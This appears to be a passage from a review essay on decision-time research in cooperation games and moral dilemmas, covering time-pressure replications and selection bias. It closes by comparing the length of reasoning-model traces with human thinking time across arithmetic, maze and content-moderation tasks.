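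Krajbich and colleagues ran the most direct test, again using the public goods game. They had 175 people make one decision at each of three payoffs, in which every player received 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9 units for each unit contributed. Rand and colleagues had originally used 0.5. At 0.3, contributing a unit costs the giver 0.7 and gives the other three players only 0.9 between them. At 0.9, it costs the giver only 0.1 and gives the others 2.7. If cooperation is intuitive, faster people should contribute more at all three payoffs. If strength of preference determines speed, whether faster people contribute more or less should depend on which option people find more attractive.

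| Return to each player per unit contributed | Average contribution | Faster half | Slower half | Correlation between time and contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 14% | 38% | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 47% | 43% | 53% | 0.10 (not significant) |
| 0.9 | 63% | 70% | 58% | −0.15 |

So changing one number in the rules switched the faster choice from selfish to generous. But the evidence is stronger at 0.3, where the correlation is very unlikely to be chance, than at 0.9, where it is barely significant (p = 0.045). The original finding also did not replicate at the original payoff. Krajbich and colleagues note that average contributions were slightly above 50% in Rand and colleagues' experiment and slightly below (47%) in theirs, which on their account would make generosity the faster choice in the first and the slower choice in the second. The data are consistent with this, but 47% was not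 significantly different from 50%, so I would put much more weight on the contrast between 0.3 and 0.9.

They concede that people may still have a real bias toward cooperation, and that time pressure might strengthen it. Their results do not address experiments that manipulate time. But finding a bias would not be enough to show that there are two processes, since a single process can start closer to one option.

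### Conflict and expectations

Rand came to agree about response times. In *Fast but not intuitive, slow but not reflective*, Evans, Dillon and Rand (2015) argued that slow decisions are a sign of conflict (being drawn to both options), not of deliberation. A person can experience either one without the other.

Their seven studies try to separate the effects of conflict from those of intuition. People who contributed an intermediate amount took longer than people who gave nearly everything or nearly nothing, so decision time plotted against contribution forms an inverted U. When the researchers made people feel more conflicted, decisions took longer and contributions moved toward the middle. When they encouraged people to rely on intuition, cooperation increased, but people felt no less conflicted and their choices were no more extreme. This last result is the most important because, if the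 fast, extreme choices had come from intuition, encouraging intuition should have produced more of them.

The inverted U explains why the simple correlation changes sign from one experiment to another. Fast decisions will be mostly selfish if more people in a sample give nothing than give everything, and mostly generous if the reverse is true. In *Cooperation and decision time*, Evans and Rand (2018) show the curve in data from 1,454 players and call it "generally incorrect" to infer intuition from freely chosen decision times. They still believe that intuition favors cooperation, but they base this on experiments that manipulate how people decide.

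What people expect of others also affects which choice is faster. In *Social Environment Shapes the Speed of Cooperation*, Nishi, Christakis and colleagues (2016) analyzed 55,968 decisions by 2,088 people in repeated games, where players learn after each round what their partners did. In the first round, cooperating was 12.5% faster than defecting (not cooperating), which on its own would suggest that cooperation is intuitive. In later rounds, however, cooperating was 6.0% faster than defecting for players whose partners had mostly cooperated in the previous round, and 4.4% slower for players whose partners had mostly defected. The researchers think people cooperated quickly in the first round because they expected others to cooperate. They also argue that the fast choices were not just careless, because they were less random than slow ones and more often matched what partners had done.

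In a repeated game, returning a partner's cooperation can also be the more profitable strategy, so expectations and payoffs are hard to separate. In *Beliefs about others' intentions determine whether cooperation is the faster choice*, Castro Santa, Exadaktylos and Soto-Faraco (2018) separated them by telling 46 participants, in each of 100 rounds, how often that round's partner cooperated, at one of five levels from never to always. The partners were fictitious, and the payoffs varied, but defecting always paid more. With expected payoffs held constant, their estimates imply that moving from a partner who never cooperates to one who always does makes cooperative decisions about 36% shorter and selfish ones about 24% longer. Cooperating was the faster choice with a partner who always cooperated, except among the 22 participants who almost never cooperated, who were faster to defect whatever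 they believed about their partner.

Castro Santa and colleagues suggest that a cooperative partner makes cooperation the default response, not just an easier one. Their data do not seem able to distinguish these possibilities, because they measured how attractive the options were only in terms of money. Someone who wants to repay a generous partner has a stronger preference for cooperating, which would make the decision faster even if cooperation were not the default.

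### Drift-diffusion fits to repeated games

A drift-diffusion fit can in principle distinguish a prior leaning toward cooperation from a preference that forms during the decision. Gallotti and Grujić (2019), in *A quantitative description of the transition between intuitive altruism and rational deliberation*, applied such a fit to repeated prisoner's dilemmas, games in which each player either cooperates or defects and earns the most by defecting against someone who cooperates. In their model, the upper boundary represented cooperating and the lower one defecting. In the larger of two experiments, 169 students on a grid each played against eight neighbors at once. In the smaller one, people played 100 rounds with one fixed partner.

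In the first round, the drift rate was about zero and the starting point was 55% to 60% of the way from the defection boundary to the cooperation boundary. Without drift, the chance of reaching the cooperation boundary equals the relative height of the starting point, which is consistent with the roughly 60% of players who cooperated. After that round, the drift rate mattered more. It moved toward cooperation in the fixed pairs, where almost everyone ended up cooperating, and toward defection on the grid, where cooperation fell to around 20%. On the grid, the starting point also moved toward defection over the rounds, but it returned to its original value after each pause.

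Average decision time depended mainly on the boundary separation, a, and little on either of these parameters. With no drift and no bias, the mean decision time is a²/4. In the first round the fitted a was about 5, which gives 6.25 seconds, and players actually took about 7. They sped up in later rounds mostly because they required less evidence before choosing, whether they were learning to cooperate or to defect.

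Gallotti and Grujić call the starting point intuition and the drift deliberation, and conclude that people begin with an intuitive leaning to cooperate that deliberation soon outweighs. Fitting the model to the data does not test whether these labels are right. A starting point can reflect what someone has learned to expect, as it did for the students in Ratcliff and McKoon's dot experiment. These decisions also took about seven seconds, much longer than the decisions the drift-diffusion model is meant for.

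Montero-Porras, Lenaerts and colleagues (2022), in *Fast deliberation is related to unconditional behaviour in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma experiments*, compared individual players' fitted parameters with how they tended to divide money between themselves and others. Evidence accumulated fastest for people who mostly cooperated or mostly defected, and slowest for people whose choices depended on what others had done. Speed therefore distinguished unconditional players from conditional ones, but not cooperators from defectors. This pattern was partly inevitable because the researchers calculated both the drift rates (the rates of evidence accumulation) and the measure of generosity from the same choices. Starting points were less consistent. In one experiment with changing partners, generous players started closer to the cooperation boundary, but on the large grid, more selfish players did.

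These results make the contrast between conflict and deliberation less clear than Evans, Dillon and Rand's experiments suggest. A player who responds to what others have done has more to consider and may also feel more torn, so a slow decision could involve both deliberation and conflict.

### Moral dilemmas

Research on moral judgment followed a similar course. In one well-known dilemma, pushing a man off a footbridge would stop a runaway trolley and save five other people. In *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, Greene and colleagues (2001) found that people took longer to approve of this kind of hands-on harm than to reject it. They attributed the extra time to the need to override an emotional response.

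*A reanalysis of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research* (McGuire et al., 2009) examined the data one dilemma at a time. Some dilemmas described harms that almost everyone quickly rejected, so they added many fast rejections to the averages and hardly any approvals. Without these dilemmas, the difference in response times disappeared. Greene accepted that this overturned his interpretation of the response times, but maintained that other evidence supported his theory.

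Baron and Gürçay (2017), in *A meta-analysis of response-time tests of the sequential two-systems model*, compared how long people take to approve or reject harm for the greater good when neither response is easier for them. Using 26 data sets, they estimated how inclined each person was to approve and how strongly each dilemma discouraged approval. When these balance, the person is equally likely to give either response. If approval came from a second process correcting the first, it should still take longer at this point. On average, approval and rejection took the same time, and a drift-diffusion model could explain the main results.

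### Modeling choices and times together

People take longer to choose between options that are close in value, so response times carry information about strength of preference that choices alone do not. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann list this as one benefit of recording response times. They cite work in which estimates of people's impatience about money were almost as predictive when based only on response times as when based on choices.

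But a response time on its own does not separate a strong preference from a lack of caution. Suppose three people playing a dictator game follow the drift-diffusion model with a neutral starting point, and all of them lean toward the selfish option:

| Person | Drift rate v | Boundary separation a | Selfish choices | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2 | 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| Ben | 4 | 2 | 99.97% | 0.25 |
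| Carl | 2 | 1.2 | 92% | 0.25 |

Over 70 choices, Anna would be generous about once and Ben almost certainly never, so it would be hard to tell them apart by their choices. A researcher can tell them apart by their times, because Ben's preference is twice as strong and he decides almost twice as fast. Carl is as fast as Ben, but this is because he demands less evidence, and his preference is no stronger than Anna's. To distinguish Carl from Ben, a researcher has to look at the choices, because Carl is generous 8% of the time. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann note that fitting choices and times jointly gives more precise estimates than fitting choices alone.

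If trace length behaves anything like decision time, the equivalent analysis for a reasoning model would combine trace lengths with how often the model refuses the same request over many attempts. A short trace that ends in refusal could come from a model that always refuses that request or from one that complies in 8% of attempts.

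## Time-pressure experiments on cooperation and their replications

Observed response times can't isolate the effect of thinking longer, because people who choose quickly may differ in other ways from people who choose slowly. Experimenters can isolate it by randomly assigning people to hurry or wait, which puts roughly the same mix of people in both groups. If the hurried group gives more, something about the instruction to hurry probably caused the difference.

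Time pressure can affect cooperation in ways other than making people rely on intuition. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann report that people under time pressure take in less information, take it in faster and switch to simpler decision rules. A player who knows that the others are also in a hurry may also expect them to behave differently.

### The ten-second limit

Two of the ten experiments that Rand, Greene and Nowak published in 2012 used time limits. One recruited online workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, and the other recruited college students to a laboratory. In both, four strangers played a public goods game once. Some participants had to decide within 10 seconds, and the others had to wait at least 10 seconds. In the laboratory, the students who met the deadline contributed 15.3 percentage points more of their money than the students who waited.

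Rand and his colleagues explained such results with their social heuristics hypothesis. In daily life people meet again and reputations matter, so cooperating usually benefits people and becomes a habit. Deliberation lets them adjust that habit to the situation. In an anonymous, one-shot game, they can only adjust toward keeping the money, so the hypothesis predicts that making people think longer will lower contributions.

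But about half of the people under pressure took longer than 10 seconds, and the researchers left them out of the comparison. Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017) analyzed the original laboratory data with everyone included in *Registered Replication Report*, and the difference shrank to 8.6 points (49.4% of the money against 40.8%). The 95% confidence interval ran from −1.8 to 19.0 points, so chance could explain the difference.

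Tinghög, Andersson, Bonn and colleagues (2013), in *Intuition and cooperation reconsidered*, ran five new experiments with about 2,500 people in three countries. None confirmed the finding, and Tinghög and colleagues called the original result an artefact of excluding some participants. Rand, Greene and Nowak (2013), in *Rand et al. reply*, answered that the effect survived the kind of reanalysis their critics had asked for and also appeared in a pooled analysis of 15 studies and 6,910 decisions. The reanalysis depended on combining the two original experiments, since neither showed a significant difference by itself when all participants were included.

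The effect may also have been real and then faded. Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester (2014), in *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?*, failed to find it in several experiments and pointed out that it had also shrunk and then disappeared in Rand's later studies on Mechanical Turk. By April 2013, the median American worker on the site reported having taken part in 10 public goods games. People with that much practice may have learned that cooperating doesn't pay in these games, in which case their intuition would no longer favor it. This explanation is plausible and can be tested by recruiting people who have never played.

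### Twenty-one laboratories

Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester later led a much larger test, a registered replication. In this kind of study, researchers fix the design and main analysis before collecting data, and publish the results whatever they are. Twenty-one laboratories in 12 countries repeated the student experiment with 3,596 participants. Rand supplied the original materials, vetted the plan and suggested adding an on-screen timer, which his own experiment lacked.

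Each student received $4 or a similar amount in local currency and used a slider to choose how much to contribute. The instructions told one group to decide as quickly as possible, in less than 10 seconds, and the other to consider the decision carefully for at least 10 seconds. Despite the timer, only 34.1% of the hurried group met the deadline, while 92.5% of the other group waited the full 10 seconds.

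| Who counts | Original laboratory experiment | 21 laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 8.6 points | −0.4 points |
| Only people who kept to the time limit | 15.3 points | 10.4 points |

With everyone included, students in both the hurried and delayed groups gave about 61% of their money on average, and the confidence interval for the difference (hurried minus delayed) ran from −2.6 to 1.9 percentage points. Differences at individual laboratories ranged from −9.4 to 7.9 points, about as much variation as chance would produce. Leaving out students who had played similar games before moved the overall estimate to −2.2 points, so the hurried group still did not give more. This counts against the idea that practice was hiding an intuitive urge to cooperate.

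In the replication, the researchers found two-thirds of the original effect when they dropped people who broke the time limit, and none of it when they kept them. Which analysis to believe depends on how dropping these people affects the comparison.

### How dropping people creates an effect

Suppose time limits have no effect on generosity. Half of people decide quickly and give 60% of their money, and half decide slowly and give 50%. An experimenter randomly assigns 100 people to each of two time conditions, so each group has about 50 people of each kind and gives about 55% on average.

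In the hurried group, the 50 slow deciders miss the deadline. In the delayed group, everyone complies, because even the quick deciders can wait 10 seconds before pressing the button. If the experimenter excludes everyone who broke the timing rules, the hurried group consists only of quick deciders and averages 60%, while the delayed group still averages 55%. Time pressure seems to have raised giving by 5 percentage points, although it didn't change how much anyone gave.

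The false effect equals the share of the hurried group that is dropped, multiplied by the gap between quick and slow deciders. If the experimenter drops half the group and quick deciders give 10 points more than slow ones, the false effect is 0.5 × 10 = 5 points. Adding participants makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias. The false effect can also be negative. In the payoff experiment by Krajbich and colleagues, with the lowest return on contributions, the faster half of the players gave 14% and the average player gave 25%. If these players had been a hurried group and the experimenter had dropped the slower half for missing the deadline, time pressure would have appeared to cut generosity by 11 points.

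The replication data closely resemble the invented example. In all 21 laboratories, the students who met the deadline gave more than the hurried group as a whole. On average, dropping the students who missed the deadline raised the hurried group's contribution by about 10 percentage points, while dropping the few who had not waited lowered the delayed group's by about 1. At the University of Copenhagen, the 42 students who met the deadline gave 73%, and the 65 who missed it gave about 41%. The hurried group there gave 7.5 points less than the delayed group when everyone was included, but 13.3 points more after the researchers dropped the students who had missed the deadline or not waited.

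Selection is a simpler explanation for the generosity of the Copenhagen 42 than time pressure. If time pressure had made people more generous, it should have raised the average of the whole group, and it did not. Bouwmeester and colleagues note that a real effect could only have been cancelled out if the latecomers had become much less generous, as though being told to hurry had made them deliberate even more than the people who were told to wait. They allow that this is possible in principle but know of no evidence for it.

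The same bias could affect an experiment on language models. If a researcher caps the length of reasoning traces and then discards every trace that the cap cut short, only the requests on which the model is naturally brief remain.

### What if hardly anyone hurried?

Counting everyone avoids the selection problem, but it measures the effect of telling people to hurry, not the effect of hurrying. If people ignore the instruction, it will have no effect even if hurrying would. In Allahabad, India, only 8 of the 88 students given a 10-second deadline met it. The deadline group averaged 41 seconds, against 43 seconds for the students told to wait, so that laboratory hardly tested time pressure.

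In the other 20 laboratories, the instructions did change how long people took. Average decision times ranged from 11.5 to 15.3 seconds in the hurried groups and from 22 to 34 seconds in the delayed groups. The typical hurried student still took longer than the time limit.

In the hurried group, 34.1% of people decided within 10 seconds, compared with 7.5% in the delayed group, so the instruction moved only about 27% of people across the 10-second line. If it affected giving only by moving people across that line, its effect on them would be the overall difference divided by 0.27. This rough correction changes the estimate from −0.4 points to about −1.4, with a range from −10 to 7, which excludes a 15-point effect but not a moderate one. The assumption is too strict, because someone who decides in 12 seconds but would otherwise have taken 25 has also hurried. Counting such people would narrow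 the range.

Time-pressure experiments are better when nearly everyone obeys the time limits. Isler, Maule and Starmer's *Is intuition really cooperative?* (2018) attempted this and reported a positive effect of time pressure on cooperation. The researchers believed it was the first such evidence from a group unconnected with Rand. The same three then joined Gächter for two larger, preregistered studies with 3,653 people in total, in which participants had an incentive to respect the limits. In the first, *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions* (Isler, Gächter and colleagues, 2021), 93.6% of the hurried group decided within 10 seconds and 88.9% of the delayed group waited. The hurried group took 6 seconds on average and the delayed group 28. The hurried group contributed 63.1% and the delayed group 64.3%, a difference that could easily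 be due to chance (p = 0.41).

This result most weakens the case for intuitive cooperation under a 10-second limit, because poor compliance can't explain it. It doesn't settle whether 10 seconds is short enough to reduce deliberation. When the researchers asked people how they had decided, the answers suggested that people with the limit had deliberated no less than people without one. A manipulation check (a test of whether a treatment changed what it was meant to change) can therefore confirm that people decided faster even if they didn't deliberate less.

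*Rethinking spontaneous giving* raises another problem with the standard design. The clock usually starts on the decision screen, after people have read the rules on an earlier screen with no time limit. They could therefore decide before the clock starts and enter their choice within three seconds. In this study, the time limit applied to a single screen that contained both the instructions and the choice, and extreme time pressure made people cooperate less in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. However, people who have to read and choose that quickly may not understand the game.

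### Misunderstanding the game

Public goods games are easy to misunderstand. Some players think that contributing everything will earn them the most money, so they make large contributions out of self-interest. The analysis of the 21-laboratory replication required participants to answer the questions about the rules correctly, and 36% did not.

Both sides of the dispute have cited players' confusion about the payoffs. Supporters of the social heuristics hypothesis can argue that this confusion hides the effect. The hypothesis says that people realize where their interest lies when they deliberate, but someone who has the payoffs backwards will still cooperate after long deliberation, so the effect should appear among people who understand the rules. Goeschl and Lohse (2018), in *Cooperation in Public Good Games. Calculated or Confused?*, worry that time pressure may itself cause confusion.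 A difference between hurried and unhurried players could then come from mistakes rather than intuition.

Confusion could make time pressure raise contributions in one sample and lower them in another, even if the samples differ only in how generous people are to begin with. Suppose people who are too rushed to think move the slider to a random position, so that they give 50% on average. Their choices would raise contributions in the original laboratory experiment, where the delayed group gave 41%, and lower them in the replication, where the delayed group gave about 61%.

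The evidence that confusion hides an intuitive urge to cooperate is weak. When Bouwmeester and colleagues excluded participants who had misunderstood the rules, the difference between the groups was −0.6 points. *The role of trust in the social heuristics hypothesis* also found no significant effect of time pressure, in its full sample (p = 0.65) or among people who had understood the game (p = 0.95). However, these exclusions may introduce bias. Participants in the replication answered the comprehension questions after making their decision, so if hurrying makes people misunderstand the game, dropping those who misunderstood undermines the random assignment, much as dropping those who answered too late does.

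Isler and colleagues tested two kinds of understanding separately, asking players what would earn an individual the most and what would earn the group the most. People who answered the individual question correctly gave less than those who got it wrong (61% against 66%), while people who answered the group question correctly gave much more (70% against 51%). An analysis that keeps only players who answered both correctly mixes these two tendencies, which partly cancel out.

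### Pooling the studies

Rand's *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (2016) combined 67 studies, with 17,647 participants in total, that promoted intuition or deliberation in several ways, including time limits. The meta-analysis distinguished between games in which selfishness is always more profitable and games in which cooperation can be. As the social heuristics hypothesis predicts, intuition increased cooperation only in the first kind, by 17.3% in relative terms. For example, if 40% of people cooperate when they deliberate, about 47% would cooperate when they rely on intuition.

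The time-pressure part of this evidence is much weaker. Bouwmeester and colleagues report that the average effect in those studies was 4.3 percentage points among people who kept to the time limits, but 1.3 points when everyone was included. Isler, Maule and Starmer found that groups unconnected with Rand had run 12 of the 27 studies of time limits in social dilemmas that the meta-analysis covered, and that none of the 12 found that time pressure increased cooperation. This split casts some doubt on a general claim about human nature, though it doesn't show that anything was wrong with the other 15 studies, which may have used better timers or less experienced players.

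A pooled average can hide this kind of difference between methods. In 2020, another meta-analysis combined 82 cooperation experiments and again found a positive overall effect, though a smaller one. No reliable effect remained without the six experiments that encouraged people to decide by emotion instead of reason. *Altruism, Fast and Slow?* (Fromell, Nosenzo and Owens, 2020) pooled 22 studies of a related behavior, altruistic giving, with more than 12,000 participants, and found an average effect very close to zero.

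Supporters consider the emotion experiments the most effective way to make people rely on intuition, and think time limits do it badly. Critics object that telling people to follow their feelings may also suggest which choice the experimenter wants, or bring to mind feelings that favor generosity. An earlier method has a similar weakness. One of the 2012 experiments had people write a paragraph about a time when intuition had served them well or careful reasoning had misled them, and it is hard to know what such a task might change besides how people think. A time limit gives people no such cue toward the generous option, so the near-zero result under time pressure is more informative.

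Rand (2019), in *Intuition, Deliberation, and Cooperation*, extended the analysis to 91 experiments on games where selfishness pays and presented the result as further evidence for the hypothesis. Capraro (2019), in *The Dual-Process Approach to Human Sociality*, a review that he revised until 2023, covers a broader literature that includes altruism and other social decisions, and reaches a different theory. He proposes that intuition favors habits of self-preservation, such as avoiding harm and not ending up worse off than others. In a public goods game, a player who gives while the others keep their money ends up worse off than they do, so this theory doesn't clearly predict that a hurried player will cooperate.

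### Time pressure and each person's prior bias

An average effect near zero could mean that time pressure does nothing, or that it makes some people more generous and others more selfish. Chen and Krajbich (2018), in *Biased Sequential Sampling Underlies the Effects of Time Pressure and Delay in Social Decision Making*, found the second pattern when people chose between two ways of dividing money with another participant. Under time pressure, people inclined to be generous became more generous and those inclined to be selfish became more selfish. Making them wait had the reverse effect on both groups.

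Chen and Krajbich explain the effect of time pressure with the drift-diffusion model, in which apparent intuition is a biased starting point. When people must hurry, they set their decision boundaries closer together, which leaves less time for evidence to correct the bias.

An invented example with two people, Dana and Eli, shows how large this effect can be. Dana starts 70% of the way from the selfish boundary to the generous one, and Eli starts 30% of the way. For both, the evidence favors generosity in half the choices (v = 0.5) and selfishness in the other half (v = −0.5). Time pressure cuts the boundary separation from 3 to 1.

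| Person | Generous choices without pressure | Generous choices under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Dana (starts nearer generous) | 65% | 69% |
| Eli (starts nearer selfish) | 35% | 31% |

In a sample with equal numbers of Danas and Elis, average generosity stays at 50% and an experimenter would report no effect. In a sample with 70% Danas, time pressure would raise generosity from 56% to 58%. A sample with mostly Elis would show a similar decrease. The same process could therefore produce positive, negative and null results in different samples, and most of the effects would be small.

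Other evidence fits the idea that some people are inclined to cooperate and others to defect. *Cooperation, Response Time, and Social Value Orientation*, a meta-analysis with 5,232 participants, found that strongly prosocial people are fast to cooperate and strongly selfish people are fast to defect. This is only weak support, because strong preferences would produce the same pattern without any starting bias. In the repeated games that Gallotti and Grujić analyzed with the drift-diffusion model, the starting bias changed at most about 10% of decisions in the large grid experiment, so a bias that a fit detects can still have a small effect.

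The account is attractive because it doesn't need two systems of thought, but the replication does not clearly support one of its predictions. If samples differ in how many generous people they contain, the effect of time pressure should vary between laboratories by more than chance, and across the 21 laboratories it did not. The differences the model predicts may be too small to detect with about 170 students in each laboratory. Chen and Krajbich used a better test, measuring each person's inclination separately and then comparing the same person's choices with and without time pressure.

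### Giving to a pot and taking from it

The wording of the dilemma can also matter. *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas* (Cone and Rand, 2014) found that time pressure increased cooperation in a public goods game presented as a competition, but not in one with the usual cooperative wording. Since a competitive frame would not suggest that people ought to cooperate, Cone and Rand argued that hurried players were following an intuition in favor of cooperating rather than a social norm prompted by the wording.

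Isler and colleagues changed what players had to do while keeping the payoffs the same. Their provision game is the usual public goods game, in which four players each get 10 tokens and choose how many to put in a shared pot. In the maintenance game, the pot already holds 40 tokens and each player can take out up to 10. Contributing nothing in the first game has the same financial result as taking 10 in the second. But contributing, as when people give blood, may feel quite different from not taking, as when they leave fish in a lake. The researchers expected taking to be the stronger temptation.

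Their first study found that people left about 7 points less in the pot than they would have given to it, and that the 10-second limit had no effect in either game. In the second study, they shortened the limit to 5 seconds and again made the other group wait 10. The hurried group took 5.2 seconds on average, slightly over the limit, and this time people's answers about how they had decided indicated more intuitive decisions under pressure.

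| Game | Time condition | Average contribution | People who contributed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provision (giving) | 5-second limit | about 66% | 0.8% |
| Provision (giving) | 10-second wait | about 66% | 4.8% |
| Maintenance (not taking) | 5-second limit | about 58% | 11.2% |
| Maintenance (not taking) | 10-second wait | about 64% | 8.3% |

In the maintenance game, hurried people were more selfish (p = 0.009), the opposite of what the social heuristics hypothesis predicts. This fits an older idea that people have selfish impulses and need self-control to overcome them. In the provision game, more people gave nothing after waiting, but the average didn't change, so the people who still gave something must have given slightly more. The increase in people giving nothing is some support for Rand's view that deliberation leads people to notice that selfishness pays.

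The evidence that time pressure affects the two games differently is weaker than it may appear from the table. The difference between them was barely significant (p = 0.046), and the researchers had not planned the comparison of people who gave nothing as a main test. The effects were also small. Isler and colleagues conclude that most one-shot cooperation comes from a widespread willingness to cooperate if others do, combined with people's expectations of what others will do, and that intuition makes only a minor difference.

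They also found that contributions in the two games differed most among the fastest decisions. Contributions were 13.5 points higher in the provision game among people who decided within 5 seconds, 3.8 points higher among those who took 5 to 10, and 1.4 points higher among those who took longer. A drift-diffusion model would produce this pattern if the wording moved the starting point and later evidence gradually outweighed it, which would make framing a special case of prior bias. But people were grouped here by how long they happened to take, so this comparison has the same weakness as the correlations that the time limits were supposed to replace.

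## Trace length compared across easy and hard cases

Researchers have given people and reasoning models the same problems and compared human thinking time with trace length. The problems that take people longest usually also produce the longest traces. These comparisons are the best evidence that trace length tracks anything about a case, and it seems to track difficulty.

### Seven kinds of problem

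De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, gave human volunteers and reasoning models seven reasoning tasks. The tasks ranged from arithmetic to ARC puzzles, in which the solver works out the rule that turned one colored grid into another and applies it to a new grid. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, the researchers timed people to the millisecond but counted tokens for the models, because a model's running time depends more on its hardware than on how much reasoning it does.

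*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports its main results for the model DeepSeek-R1. The correlation between trace length and human response time averaged 0.57 among problems of the same type and was 0.97 when whole tasks were compared. Arithmetic took people the least time and the model the fewest tokens, and the ARC puzzles took the most of both.

The correlation of 0.97 across tasks comes from only seven points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to almost 1. A high value is also unsurprising, since almost any solver would work longer on ARC puzzles than on two-digit sums. The correlation of 0.57 within tasks is more informative because problems within a task share a format. At that level, trace length accounts for about a third of the variation in how long people took.

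Long questions could produce some of this correlation, since they take people longer to read and may give a model more to write about. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, checked for this on problems that ask for the best explanation of some facts. Question length correlated strongly with people's response times (0.67), so Arthur subtracted the response time and token count that each question's length predicted, then correlated what was left. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the remaining correlation was still very unlikely to be due to chance. It also did not change significantly when Arthur kept only the problems that both people and models got right.

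### Objections and replies

*PNAS*, which published the study by de Varda and colleagues, later printed three critical letters and the researchers' replies. In one letter, Marin Dujmović used an analogy between birds and cars to argue that two systems can behave alike without working alike. Suppose, as an invented example, that someone times a bird and a car over 100 routes. The times will correlate closely because both take longer over longer distances, even though the bird flies and the car runs on wheels.

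De Varda and colleagues replied that they were describing a match at the rational level, which concerns what a problem demands of any good solver, not at the algorithmic level, which concerns the steps a particular solver takes. This is a reasonable defense of their finding, but in making it they give up any inference about the model's steps. That inference matters for safety decisions because it would tell us whether a model refused on impulse or after weighing the request.

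Yueqing Hu, the first author of *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, objected in another letter that traces may be a kind of performance, helping the model produce its next words without faithfully recording its computations. De Varda and his co-authors answered that a trace does not have to be faithful for its length to match the effort of human thinking, and that people's reports of their own thinking are not fully faithful either. De Varda had already told MIT News that traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, and that the real computation probably does not happen in language. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* compared what models write with their internal activity and found frequent mismatches, especially early in traces on easier tasks.

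A model might write longer traces for harder cases even if the content of those traces is mostly nonsense. A reader could then use trace length to rank the cases by difficulty without learning how the model decided them.

Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, proposed a different cause for the correlation. The models learned from data in which harder problems came with longer worked solutions, so they may write more on hard problems simply because they are reproducing that pattern. As evidence, Vankov and colleagues compared 12 additions with one-digit or two-digit numbers. People took longer over the two-digit ones, but GPT-OSS-120B wrote about the same number of tokens for both. (They also changed the model's reasoning effort, which hardly affected accuracy in five of six tasks.)

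Hu and Wang tested arithmetic more thoroughly, with 168 problems and two sizes of GPT-OSS. They compared subtraction with addition, sums with carrying to sums without, three numbers with two, and two digits with one. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the models' traces were longer for the version that people find harder. But the 48 are the same 16 comparisons repeated at three effort settings, which barely changed the length of arithmetic traces, so the evidence is weaker than the count suggests. Still, the traces matched people in some detail. Carrying reliably slowed people down when problems were written in digits but not when they were written in words, and the larger model's traces showed the same difference.

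Question length alone does not easily explain that detail, but the model could be recalling worked sums from its training data that had the carrying written out. Hu and Wang also report that models trained to copy another model's traces match human times much less closely, which is some evidence against pure imitation.

### Familiar and unfamiliar mazes

The recall objection is difficult to test on a commercial model because outsiders do not know what data it was trained on. *Performative Thinking?* avoids this by training a small model from scratch on mazes alone. The researchers generated 500,000 mazes on a 30-by-30 grid, solved each one with A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, and recorded every step of the search. The model learned to write out such a record before giving its path. The number of steps A* needs measures a maze's difficulty exactly, and no one has an equivalent measure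 for requests to a chatbot.

The model solved 80% of 1,000 new mazes made by the same method as its training mazes. Trace length rose with difficulty only on mazes like these. The model also attempted 100 grids with no walls, where it only had to move from start to goal, and found a valid path on 5 of them. On some of the easiest of these grids, it kept writing until it reached the limit of about 32,000 tokens.

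This experiment shows that a link between length and difficulty can come from imitating examples that have the link, and that it can stop holding when the problems change. It does not show that the link in DeepSeek-R1 comes from imitation, because the maze model learned only by copying search records, whereas the developers of large reasoning models also reward correct answers. The result on open grids is particularly hard to generalize because the model failed on 95% of them, and when a model cannot solve a problem, the length of its trace may depend mostly on that failure.

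The researchers conclude that trace length depends on how far a problem is from the training data, not on how much computation it requires. That conclusion seems too strong to draw from one small model. But if it is right, it matters for safety, because people often disguise harmful requests in forms absent from a model's training data to get them past the model. If the link between length and difficulty weakens on unfamiliar problems, it will be least reliable on those requests.

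### Comparing offensive posts

Unlike arithmetic problems and mazes, many safety decisions have no right answer. The closest comparison to a safety decision is a content moderation experiment in *AI Reasoning Effort Mirrors Human Decision Time on Content Moderation Tasks* (Davidson, 2025; expanded November 2026). In the experiment, 1,854 adults in the United States each saw the hateful conduct policy of the platform X and 15 pairs of invented social media posts. They chose the post in each pair that was more likely to break the policy. Six reasoning models then judged the same pairs.

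Davidson built the posts from templates, randomly varying the slur, the topic, the apparent race and gender of the user, swearing, replies and the number of likes. The slur had seven settings, from none through a generic insult to racist language, which Davidson ranked by offensiveness using earlier ratings. When one post contains a racist slur and the other contains none, the choice is easy. When both contain the same slur, the chooser has to look for something else to separate them. (In Krajbich and colleagues' terms, the preference is weak.)

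This design is strong because chance determined which pairs were hard, before anyone measured a response time or a trace. After removing decisions that took at most one second or more than two minutes, Davidson analyzed 27,071 pairs. People took 31% longer when both posts had the same slur, and the models' traces were 51% to 306% longer.

| Model | Average trace (tokens) | Extra length when slurs match | Correlation with human time, single decisions | Correlation with human time, grouped by slurs |
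|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 898 | 51% | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| o3 | 304 | 107% | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 4 | 781 | 142% | 0.19 | 0.93 |
| Kimi-VL | 414 | 194% | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Grok 4 | 1,600 | 222% | 0.16 | 0.86 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2,101 | 306% | 0.18 | 0.91 |

The average lengths can't be used to rank the models by effort, because models divide text into tokens differently, and o3 ran at its highest effort setting while Gemini adjusted its own amount of reasoning.

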